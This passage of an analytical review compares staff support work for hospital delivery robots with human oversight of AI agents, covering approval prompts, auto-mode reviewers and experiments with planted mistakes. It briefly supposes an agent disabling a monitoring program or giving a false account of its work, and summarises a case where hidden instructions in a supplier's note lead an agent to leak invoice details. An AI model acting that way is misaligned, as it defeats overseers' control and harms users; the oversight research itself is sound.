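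They compared this rule with several others. One sends robots at random, about as often as the support-aware rule does. Another makes the same forecast but leaves out support work. A third follows the support-aware rule but sends a robot only if someone idle can load it and someone idle can receive it. Otherwise, a transporter takes the item.

| Rule | Robot trips a day | Calls to staff a day | Trips begun with no idle transporter | Staff minutes released a day | Mean weighted lateness (minutes) |
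|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.97 |
| Support-aware | 2.6 | 6.5 | 46% | 11.9 | 1.08 |
| Support-aware with gate | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% | 6.5 | 0.99 |
| Random | 2.7 | 6.7 | 18% | 14.2 | 1.12 |
| Forecast without support | 6.6 | 16.5 | 27% | 31.2 | 1.24 |

The percentages cover only the conditions in which transporters gave at least some of the support. Under the support-aware rule, 46 percent of robot trips began when no transporter was idle, compared with 18 percent under the random rule, although both rules sent robots about equally often. A robot is most likely to reduce the forecast lateness when requests are piling up, but they pile up because the transporters, who also load and unload the robot, are busy. Under the support-aware rule, it took an average of 6.3 minutes for someone to arrive after each call, compared with 4.9 minutes under the random rule.

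The timing of calls can therefore matter as much as their number. Leaving support out of the forecast increased lateness by 0.163 minutes per request. When the rule using that forecast was limited to as many robot trips as the support-aware rule made, the difference shrank by a little under half. The rest came from sending robots on the wrong trips. When transporters did all the support, 95 percent of the limited rule's robot trips carried urgent specimens, and 96 percent were late.

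The gate nearly halved the calls, reduced lateness, and cut the time robots waited for people from 36 to under 16 minutes a day. Some trips still began with no idle transporter because the program's information about workers could be ten minutes old. Most of the improvement came from sending fewer robots, and the gate freed only about half as much staff time. The researchers added the gate after seeing the other results, so it needs to be tested on another hospital's data.

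People working without robots still had the lowest average lateness. Their advantage came from the conditions in which staff were unavailable 80 percent of the time. When staff were more available, the support-aware rule did about as well as people alone, but it gave the two robots fewer than three trips a day combined. Siwek and Świetlicka write that such a fleet "would hardly justify its cost."

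One way to use the robots more was to send one whenever workers were idle at both ends and the deadline allowed. This rule produced about 41 trips a day and freed more than three hours of staff time, but it also called staff 100 times a day and nearly doubled lateness compared with using people alone. It would look like the most successful rule in a report that gave only the trips and hours.

Even the amount of staff time released can overstate how much robots help staff. When transporters did all the support, the forecast without support released 31 minutes a day, yet transporters lost 11 more minutes of their other duties than they did without robots. Suppose a robot saves a transporter a six-minute walk at nine o'clock, when nothing else is waiting, but needs three minutes of help at ten, when the transporter is due to move beds. The transporter has gained three minutes overall, but the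 beds are late. The nurses who complained about interruptions were objecting to this kind of bad timing, which can also happen with an AI agent's approval prompts.

### Where robots would do better

The largest gain in the simulation came from letting robots leave their loads in a receptacle instead of handing them to someone. This cut the robots' disadvantage in lateness by about half and freed 24 minutes of staff time a day instead of 18. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the simulation did not count the work of emptying the receptacle or account for it filling up.

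Robots also do better where someone already works at their destination. In the simulation, with local workers who were unavailable 40 percent of the time and 10 or 20 percent more requests than usual, robots produced less lateness than people alone. The post-partum unit that welcomed the TUG also had a maintenance worker on hand to load it. But such help adds little staff time only if those workers are there for other reasons. The 95 simulated local workers added 2,280 staffed hours a day to the transporters' 496. When the researchers kept the total at 496 hours by replacing some transporters with local workers, no version did as well as the full team of transporters without robots.

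Adding robots or making them as fast as people increased lateness, because the dispatcher then used them more and each trip still needed support. Robots also did not make up for a shortage of transporters, since they depended on the remaining transporters. Restricting the robots to nights removed their disadvantage only because they then made hardly any trips.

Letting a robot collect several loads on one trip delayed deliveries further. Each load had to be loaded and received separately, and the program added loads without forecasting the effect. This result is consistent with the experience in Qingdao, where the pharmacy packs many bags into one box for each ward. To benefit from larger loads, a hospital has to reduce handovers as well as trips.

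Long trips with bulky, routine loads are therefore the most promising, especially if they run on a schedule and end where someone is already working or where the robot can leave its load. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* similarly concludes, from 53 hours of observation in an American hospital, that robots currently suit background and auxiliary roles best. That study looked for obstacles to using robots and did not time deliveries. To confirm the simulation's results, a hospital would have to record every minute staff spend on a robot, including the walk to reach it, and note what they were doing when it called them.

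## Why the findings arose, and what they predict for AI agents

The figures from Freiburg do not apply directly to AI agents, which have no carts to load and never wait for elevators. The causes behind the hospital findings may still apply. Most of the theories that describe such causes are older than the robot studies and come from research on office software, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear power.

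### Work for some, benefits for others

Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, asked why companies kept losing money on software for groups. (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work.) The simplest example is a meeting scheduler. A manager enters the names of the people who should attend, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a time when everyone is free. It works only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar, and in the 1980s mainly managers did, often with a secretary's help. A subordinate without one looked free all day, so the program would book meetings that clashed with their other work. To prevent this, subordinates would have to maintain calendars they had no other use for, while the manager who called the meeting would benefit.

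The people who approve such software are usually managers too. They can easily picture themselves using it but tend to overlook the work it requires of others. Grudin warned that others might not do this work, leaving the software open to "neglect or sabotage". Organizations also find it hard to learn from these failures. A researcher can spend an hour watching one person use a spreadsheet, but a group's reactions develop over days or weeks and depend on rank, motives and money.

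The hospitals fit this description well. The Danish porters lost time because of the kitchen's robots, a British pharmacy manager admitted forgetting the assistants, and none of the five Norwegian and Scottish hospitals had worked out whether its vehicles saved money.

Grudin also gives an example of sabotage. An employee used a project management program to report an urgent problem, and the program began requesting progress reports to forward to the chief executive. Employees soon stopped reporting problems. The program alerted its administrator that they had stopped using it, and complaints followed. The employees then wrote small programs that occasionally opened files and changed the dates, so the automatic monitor would register activity. The organization eventually withdrew the system. Grudin's account is second-hand, but it shows how people can sabotage software without physically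 tampering with a machine, and leave records that look normal.

Grudin thinks the best remedy is to make sure that everyone who does the extra work also benefits from it. An organization can also make the work part of people's jobs, as happened when programmers came to accept documenting their code. But organizations usually reorganize only for large, expensive systems. Norwegian hospitals created operator posts for their guided vehicles, which were a large investment. An AI agent may come as a subscription or as a new feature in software a firm already has, so the firm is less likely to create a post for it.

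In a later article, *Groupware and Social Dynamics*, Grudin again attributed many expensive failures to what group software requires of its users rather than to technical problems. The evidence consists of selected cases, and some of the products also had technical faults. But the theory also accounts for successes such as email, which gives everyone similar benefits and burdens because people both send and receive it.

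### The tasks that automation leaves behind

Support work can be difficult as well as unfairly divided. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looks at industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In Sønderborg, for example, the kitchen staff still had to do the work at both ends of every trip.

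One of the remaining tasks is taking over in an emergency. Operators who only watch a process lose the skill of controlling it and know less about its current state. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for that, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong. This problem explains little about the hospitals, since nurses don't forget how to carry a blood sample, but it matters more for a programmer who has let an agent write all the code for a year.

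The operator's other task is monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because they can copy figures without taking them in. When a computer weighs more factors and decides faster than any person could, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

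Automation can also hide a fault. If a control system keeps compensating for a slow leak, the readings stay normal until the system can no longer compensate. Bainbridge concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously." A delivery robot that stops in the middle of a corridor does fail obviously, even if nobody can tell why it stopped.

Some operators preferred to do the work themselves. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. In another researcher's experiment, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. The Danish kitchen workers who walked beside their robots had a similar problem.

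*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, applies the paper to offices where AI agents do the work and a person watches for trouble. The comparison is reasonable, though the half-hour limit on attention comes from people watching displays where almost nothing happened. Reading an agent's work is more varied, so people may stay attentive longer.

### Relying on automation too much or too little

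In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They also described abuse, in which designers or managers automate a function without considering how this will affect people's performance, so the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers did not account for how rare the problem is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a monitoring program flags nine of the ten. If it also flags 5 percent of the 990 harmless actions, it raises about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false. Staff who learn to ignore the program because most of its alarms are false will also miss most of the harmful actions.

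The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats reliance as a choice between the machine and a manual method. People choose badly if they misjudge how useful either one is, or do not realize they have a choice.

A hypothetical example shows how time affects that choice. A task takes 20 minutes by hand, and checking an agent's version takes 12. The agent makes a serious mistake one time in 20, which takes an hour to repair. Approving the work unread therefore leads to an average of three minutes of repairs per task, and a user who wants to save time will not check it. If the mistake takes ten hours to repair, the average rises to 30 minutes, and checking is the quickest option. If checking also takes 25 minutes, because the user has to repeat most of the work, doing the task by hand is quickest.

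The example assumes that checks catch every mistake and that people make none of their own. It also assumes that the user has to repair any mistakes. If another department has to do the ten hours of repairs, approving work without reading it is still the quickest option for the user, though it is the worst for the organization.

### Nurses' workarounds with medication systems

Nurses face similar choices with electronic medication systems, which hospitals introduced to prevent errors. Nurses are supposed to wheel a computer to the bedside, check the patient's identity, give the medicine and sign for it. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied what nurses actually did on six wards in two Australian hospitals. They observed all or part of 91 shifts and held 46 interviews and seven focus groups.

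Some nurses left the computer in the corridor and memorized what it displayed. Others prepared medicines for several patients at once, with bed numbers written on alcohol wipes, or marked late medicines as delayed to clear the overdue alert. Certain medicines required a second nurse as a witness at the bedside, but sometimes both nurses signed while preparing the medicine and only one went to the patient. The record then showed a bedside check that had not happened. A record of approval prompts has the same weakness, since it shows that someone clicked to approve an action but not whether they read the prompt.

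Carelessness alone does not explain what these nurses did. Some left the computer outside isolation rooms to avoid spreading resistant bacteria, and confirmed who the patient was in other ways. *Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice* (Bianchi and Ghirotto, 2021) reports interviews with 16 nurses at a Swiss hospital, who described skipping steps to make time for patients. One said that thirty seconds "seems nothing, but it's a lot of time". *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviews 58 studies and concludes that workarounds can both make care possible and endanger it, though few of the studies had measured the effects.

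Units also differed. In the Australian hospitals, nurses who moved between wards followed each ward's customs, and some wards did not accept workarounds. At one hospital, the alert for overdue medicines appeared beside patients' names, where colleagues could work out which nurse was late, and nurses felt they had failed. At the other, a team shared responsibility for the medicines and the alert appeared only inside a patient's record. Nurses there generally took the alert as a useful reminder.

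Nurses told Debono and colleagues that managers tacitly expected them to break some rules. One rule allowed only permanent staff to hold the keys on a ward, but managers put temporary nurses in charge when it suited them. One of these nurses expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong. These accounts show what nurses feared, but not how often hospitals punished them. A firm could create the same fear by requiring staff to review everything an agent writes while setting deadlines too short for them to do it.

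### Who answers for a machine

The operator of a machine is usually responsible for what it does if it works as the manual describes; otherwise, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn do not fit this arrangement. Suppose an elevator system learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias argues that we cannot justly blame people for what they could not foresee or control.

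Human supervision does not always close the gap. A person can't supervise a machine that works too fast or has better information. In other cases, supervision would make the machine unnecessary. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. If an expert could check every result, nobody would need the program. Software agents also act out of their makers' sight, so a maker may not learn of a fault until much later.

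This argument doesn't explain why the robots in Sønderborg stayed stuck, because they could get stuck without learning anything. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) offer a better explanation. They distinguish four situations: nobody deserves blame; people cannot explain their decisions to each other; public agencies cannot explain theirs to citizens; and people are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. The kitchen's problem was closest to the last. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a bureaucracy can create responsibility gaps without any learning machine, because so many people contribute to each outcome.

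Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that too many people are responsible, rather than too few. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A truck driver who hits a child through sheer bad luck still owes the parents an explanation. If an autonomous vehicle kills someone, its engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have to answer for it. Most philosophers do not accept that people can be morally responsible in this way without fault. Whichever side is right, an organization has a practical problem, because robots can stand idle even when plenty of people are responsible, as happened in the Sønderborg kitchen.

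People may still find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame despite having little control, which protects the technology's reputation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Newspapers blamed human error, although information in the control room had misled the operators about how much water there was.

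In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Its software had failed to recognize her, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Soon afterward, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

The operators did make mistakes in these cases. Elish chose famous accidents to explain the idea, so the cases do not show how often this happens. In one counterexample, the manufacturer was blamed when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses. The public heard about those accidents only after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way to see the fault.

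The evidence from hospitals about who gets blamed is also mixed. Pharmacy staff suspected the assistants when the pharmacy's robot delivered the wrong medicine, but elsewhere staff blamed robots for problems that porters or the wireless network had caused. People could at least see those robots, whereas an agent's mistake may reach a customer in an email signed with an employee's name.

### Five predictions

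The theories and the hospital studies together support five predictions about AI agents in organizations. The predictions describe tendencies across many units, so one exception would not refute them. Parasuraman and Riley also warn that individuals differ too much for anyone to predict reliably who will use automation.

1. Some units will oversee an agent well and others will oversee the same agent badly, depending on their workload and how much they benefit from it. Good oversight here means catching the mistakes that matter and stopping the agent when necessary, but not needlessly. An organization could test this by planting the same errors in an agent's work in several departments. If they all caught about the same share, or if the differences depended on something else, such as technical skill, the prediction would be wrong.

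2. Support work will fall on people who have no time set aside for it, and organizations will leave it out when they report savings. For an agent, this work includes writing instructions, finding files, answering questions, checking results and repairing mistakes that reach other departments. Two findings would count against the prediction. Organizations might routinely give people hours for this work and subtract them from the savings, or careful timing might show that the work takes hardly any time.

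3. Where checking costs people more than it seems worth to them, they will do the task themselves or approve the agent's work unread. This would be false if people read just as carefully when checks are long and rarely find anything. Making checks quicker should also lead people to do more of them. If it does not, people may be skipping checks for some other reason.

4. People who bear an agent's costs without benefiting will obstruct it, and its overseers will struggle to tell obstruction from malfunction. They might withhold documents, refuse access or give careless answers to its questions. The first half fails if people who benefit from the agent obstruct it just as often, and the second if overseers can usually find the cause quickly. Fear of replacement complicates the test, because an employee may benefit from an agent now and expect to lose their job to it later.

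5. Without a named and available person to deal with faults, faults will persist, and blame will fall on whoever was nearest. Availability matters because the technician in Aabenraa had a phone number but also had other duties. Evidence against this would be that faults last no longer where nobody has the job, or that investigations usually hold the people who chose, set up or built the agent responsible.

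### Where agents differ from robots

Some differences between robots and agents make these predictions more likely to hold, and others make them less likely:

| Delivery robot | AI agent | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Usually fails by stopping | Can fail by continuing | Strengthens 3 and 5, partly reverses 2 |
| Slow | Fast | Strengthens unread approval in 3, weakens doing the task by hand |
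| A cart has arrived or it hasn't | Wrong work can look right | Strengthens unread approval in 3 |
| Visible to anyone in the corridor | Visible to few people | Strengthens 5, weakens open obstruction in 4 |
| In one place at a time | In many places at once | Strengthens 5 |
| Does one kind of job | Does many kinds of jobs | Strengthens 1, has mixed effects on 2 |
| Does not resist supervision | May act against its supervision | Makes causes harder to identify in 4 |

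The most important difference between robots and agents is probably how they fail. If a robot blocks a corridor, somebody has to move it. An agent that has misunderstood a task can hand in finished work without anyone having to step in. Robots took up more staff time than hospitals expected. Agents may take up less than they should if staff stop checking their work, so a low figure for support time would refute the prediction about support work only if the unchecked work also contained few serious errors.

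The hospital robots mostly led to disuse, but AI agents seem more likely to lead to misuse because they are faster. Danish kitchen workers fetched carts by hand because the robots were slow. Few people will want to spend an afternoon on something that an agent does in five minutes, but checking the agent's work may take an hour. If the result also reads well, they have less reason to suspect a mistake.

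An agent's faults may also stay hidden for longer than a robot's. A visitor can find a robot stuck in a corridor, but an agent using an outdated price list may put the wrong price on hundreds of invoices before a customer complains. Once the firm finds the cause, though, it can correct every copy of the agent at once, while a hospital with 20 dirty sensors has to clean each one.

Support work is harder to plan for agents than for robots because agents do a wider range of tasks. One department may use an agent to summarize meetings and another to write contracts, which only a lawyer can check properly. So the differences between units should be larger than they were with robots, but harder to trace to workload or benefit. Agents can also take over some of the support work by finding files or checking each other's work, which could save a lot of time. But somebody still has to notice when the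 checking agent is wrong, as with Bainbridge's alarms.

Open obstruction should be less common with AI agents than with robots, because colleagues usually can't switch off another department's agent or lock it in a room, but they can still obstruct it quietly. Logs should make the cause of a problem easier to find than it was for the kitchen staff, who had only a dot on a map. But a log that shows an agent used an old document may not show whether a colleague supplied it by mistake or on purpose.

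The hospital robots are least informative about systems that act against their supervision. A delivery robot does not turn off the map operators use to track it, but an AI agent with access to a firm's systems might disable a monitoring program that blocks its task, or give a false account of what it did. Overseers would then have to consider interference by the agent as well as malfunction and obstruction by staff, and they could trust the log only if the agent could not change it. None of the five predictions covers how often this will happen, and it cannot be estimated from the hospital studies.

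### Would better agents solve the problem?

A critic could accept all the hospital findings and still reject the predictions, because many of the robots were slow and unreliable. In Odense, where the robots suited the job, staff used them all day. AI agents are also improving quickly, and a capable enough agent could find its own files, check its own work and wait for a good moment to ask a question. The predictions would then hold for only a few years, and organizations that hired people to oversee agents would soon not need them.

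Past cases give the critic some support. One of the failures in Grudin's paper was software that let people question a database in ordinary language. Companies had put 1,000 developers and hundreds of millions of dollars into it, but none of these ventures was profitable by 1985. Grudin argued that the software appealed to managers, who pictured themselves asking an occasional question, but made more work for frequent users. He also suggested that ordinary language might suit computers if neural networks gave them a more human-like intelligence. Language models are neural networks, and people now routinely give them instructions in ordinary language, so better technology removed much of the problem in this case. Elish also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

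Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. Elish's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, is an example. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft they monitored more than controlled. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to take over, but they failed to correct a recoverable stall. The plane hit the ocean less than five minutes later.

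The strength of this reply depends on how reliable the agent is. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 100 tasks and a reviewer catches nine, so one gets through. A better agent makes only one mistake in 100 tasks, but the reviewer no longer expects mistakes and catches only one in five. On average, 0.8 mistakes per 100 tasks still get through, although the agent makes a tenth as many. If the agent improves to one mistake in 1,000 tasks, only 0.1 per 100 get through with no review at all. The critic is then right, as long as the organization doesn't respond by giving the agent riskier work.

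Better performance also does not determine who benefits or who is held responsible for the mistakes that remain. The porters in Sønderborg would have gained nothing from a robot that never broke down, though it would have annoyed them less. If an agent acts against its supervision, greater capability could even make this harder to detect. The predictions about obstruction and blame should therefore hold even as agents improve, while the prediction about support work could well become obsolete.

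Organizations can test the critic's view by measuring both support time and uncaught mistakes as agents improve. If both fall, the critic is more likely to be right. If support time falls but serious mistakes keep getting through, people have stopped checking too early.

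## Usage records and experiments: how people supervise AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents keep records of what their users approve, refuse and interrupt. In experiments, researchers plant mistakes in an agent's work to see who catches them. The records cover real work but rarely show whether anyone missed a mistake. The experiments show this, but their participants are not doing their own jobs. Together, the records and experiments help test the predictions that organizations leave support work out when they calculate savings and that people stop checking when it takes more effort than it seems worth.

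### How far agents go alone

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 86 systems they analyzed from the survey, all in use or on trial, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. The interviewed teams deliberately restricted their agents to make them reliable. Sixteen of the 20 set the sequence of tasks in advance. One let its agent write bug reports for engineers but not change anything in the live system.

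These agents depended on people to check their output. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74 percent said that people did this checking. It is unclear whether organizations counted this work. Most builders wanted to raise productivity, but only 39 percent compared the agent with ordinary software or with people doing the same job. The interviewed teams usually measured the gain by the total time a task took. Like the delivery times from the hospital in Qingdao, that total does not show how much of the time a person spent working.

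This gives some support to the prediction about savings, but the survey is a year old, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. Later studies examine the checking more closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one technology company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so they could review the result afterward instead of watching the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners who set limits beforehand, follow the agent as it works or check what it has done. How closely they supervise the agent depends on the risk, their trust in it and the time they have.

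### Approvals and interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, uses session logs to compare how new and experienced users supervise Claude Code. People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

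Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversee the agent differently, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each action. The Decoder was more sceptical, stressing that these users give the agent more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

The interruptions partly support Anthropic's view. If experienced users had stopped watching, they would probably interrupt less than beginners. But users don't interrupt only to correct mistakes. In 32 percent of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 percent came when users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product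 enough to stay, so comparing them with beginners does not show how any one person changed.

Less approval therefore does not necessarily mean less oversight. But the logs cannot show whether intervening works as well as approving, because they record users' interventions but not the times a user should have intervened and didn't.

People were also less involved in harder work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of individual actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on complex ones, among agents that its customers had built. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stops to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but it doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently.

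The best evidence that better agents need less help comes from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the view that better agents will make the predictions obsolete. However, Anthropic used its own model to judge which sessions had succeeded, so the figures may not reflect mistakes that both the model and the staff missed.

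### Approval without reading

Users who still get approval prompts nearly always approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. A high rate does not prove that people are careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

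But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. This fits the prediction about checking, because one plan shapes the whole task, while a prompt is one of "dozens or hundreds" of decisions a day. People may also reject a workable plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between 39 and 3 percent does not measure attention alone.

Many people stopped the agent from asking for approval, instead of doing the task themselves or approving it unread as predicted. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands through automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some 62 percent had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Hinds's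 co-workers did much the same when they turned down a robot's volume.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. Logs from before and after that date are hard to compare, because any later fall in approvals will reflect the new default as well as users' habits.

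Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's broader sample were software work, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Lawyers can't test a contract the way programmers can test code by running it, so lawyers who use agents might trust them less than programmers do, or they might find checking so slow that they skip it. Anthropic also cannot see whether a customer's staff review an agent's output later in another program.

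### Experiments with planted mistakes

To find out how well people review prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

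This is the strongest evidence that people approve actions without reading them, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own code, so a disaster would not have harmed them. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. Even if people were three times as careful with their own code, though, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

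People caught a larger share of unwanted actions when such actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these unwanted actions and spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

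The contrast with Anthropic's testers fits the idea that people check less when they rarely find anything. But a plain-language request to read private messages is also easier to judge than a computer command. Some of Yan's participants may also have realized the assistant was overstepping and not minded. Of those who approved each action, 88 percent let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

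Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 percent of unwanted actions. They had an average of 11 prompts to answer instead of 18, and felt no less in control. So fewer prompts do not necessarily make people consider each one more carefully. Yan placed some later recruits directly in this group, so assignment was not fully random.

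More information helps, but it takes time to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to spot the problem.

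Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 32 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 44 |
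| The same facts, with the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Reviewers with the fullest information took at least twice as long as those with the short description, reported putting in much more effort, and still approved about a quarter to a third of the unsafe requests. These volunteers had nothing else to do, but an employee with a deadline might not spend 33 seconds on a prompt that is almost certainly harmless.

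### Mistakes that people miss after checking

Some people look at an agent's work and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

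Many of these participants had examined the code before approving it. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misunderstood it. The prediction about checking is therefore too simple, because people can try to check and still learn nothing useful. On average, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so five more minutes of reading might not have been enough to find the defect.

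Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one with an obvious failure, and only one of 11 when they did a task with correct code in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest why silent mistakes are harder to oversee than stopped robots, since people are reminded that a robot can fail each time it gets stuck.

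Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason to doubt that experienced Claude Code users spot more mistakes just because they have used it a lot.

Explanations can even make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could judge answers from an agent that searches the web. The usual display lists everything the agent did, with screenshots. The researchers built another that also lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a large technology firm tried both.

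With the new display, participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly, compared with 73 percent before, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 12. They took 221 seconds per answer instead of 233. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. Green check marks may have contributed, because they appeared beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if it had not met it. In an earlier round, participants often defended wrong answers by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable.

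Participants in both this experiment and that of Hossain and colleagues had to review everything, so the part of the prediction about people checking more often when checks are quicker remains untested.

### From one agent to ten

The experiments give enough timings to estimate how many agents one person can oversee. Suppose a developer's agent takes 500 actions a day, 100 of which need approval, and hands in eight pieces of finished work. These numbers are assumptions, though 100 approval prompts a day fits Anthropic's "dozens or hundreds". Each prompt took eight seconds in Yan's experiment, and 16 or 33 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, depending on the display. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment took about 225 seconds to review a finished answer.

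| Review work per day | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts at 8 seconds each | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Prompts at 16 seconds each | 27 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Prompts at 33 seconds each | 55 minutes | 9 hours 10 minutes |
| Finished work at 225 seconds each | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

With one agent, the developer spends 43 to 85 minutes a day on review, depending on how carefully they read. With ten, review takes more than seven hours at the quickest pace and more than 14 at the most careful. Ten agents would send a prompt every 29 seconds on average over an eight-hour day, so a developer who spends 33 seconds on each would never catch up, even without looking at any finished work.

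The example leaves out the time it takes to write instructions, repair mistakes and return to interrupted work. It also spreads the prompts evenly over the day, although they could pile up at busy moments, as the robots' calls did in the Freiburg simulation. Some finished work would take much longer than 225 seconds to check.

Automated review can reduce interruptions while leaving the developer almost as much to judge. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks. If the reviewer checked all 1,000 requests from the ten agents and passed every blocked one to the developer, the developer would get 40 prompts a day, which would take 22 minutes to read carefully. Reviewing the finished work would still take five hours.

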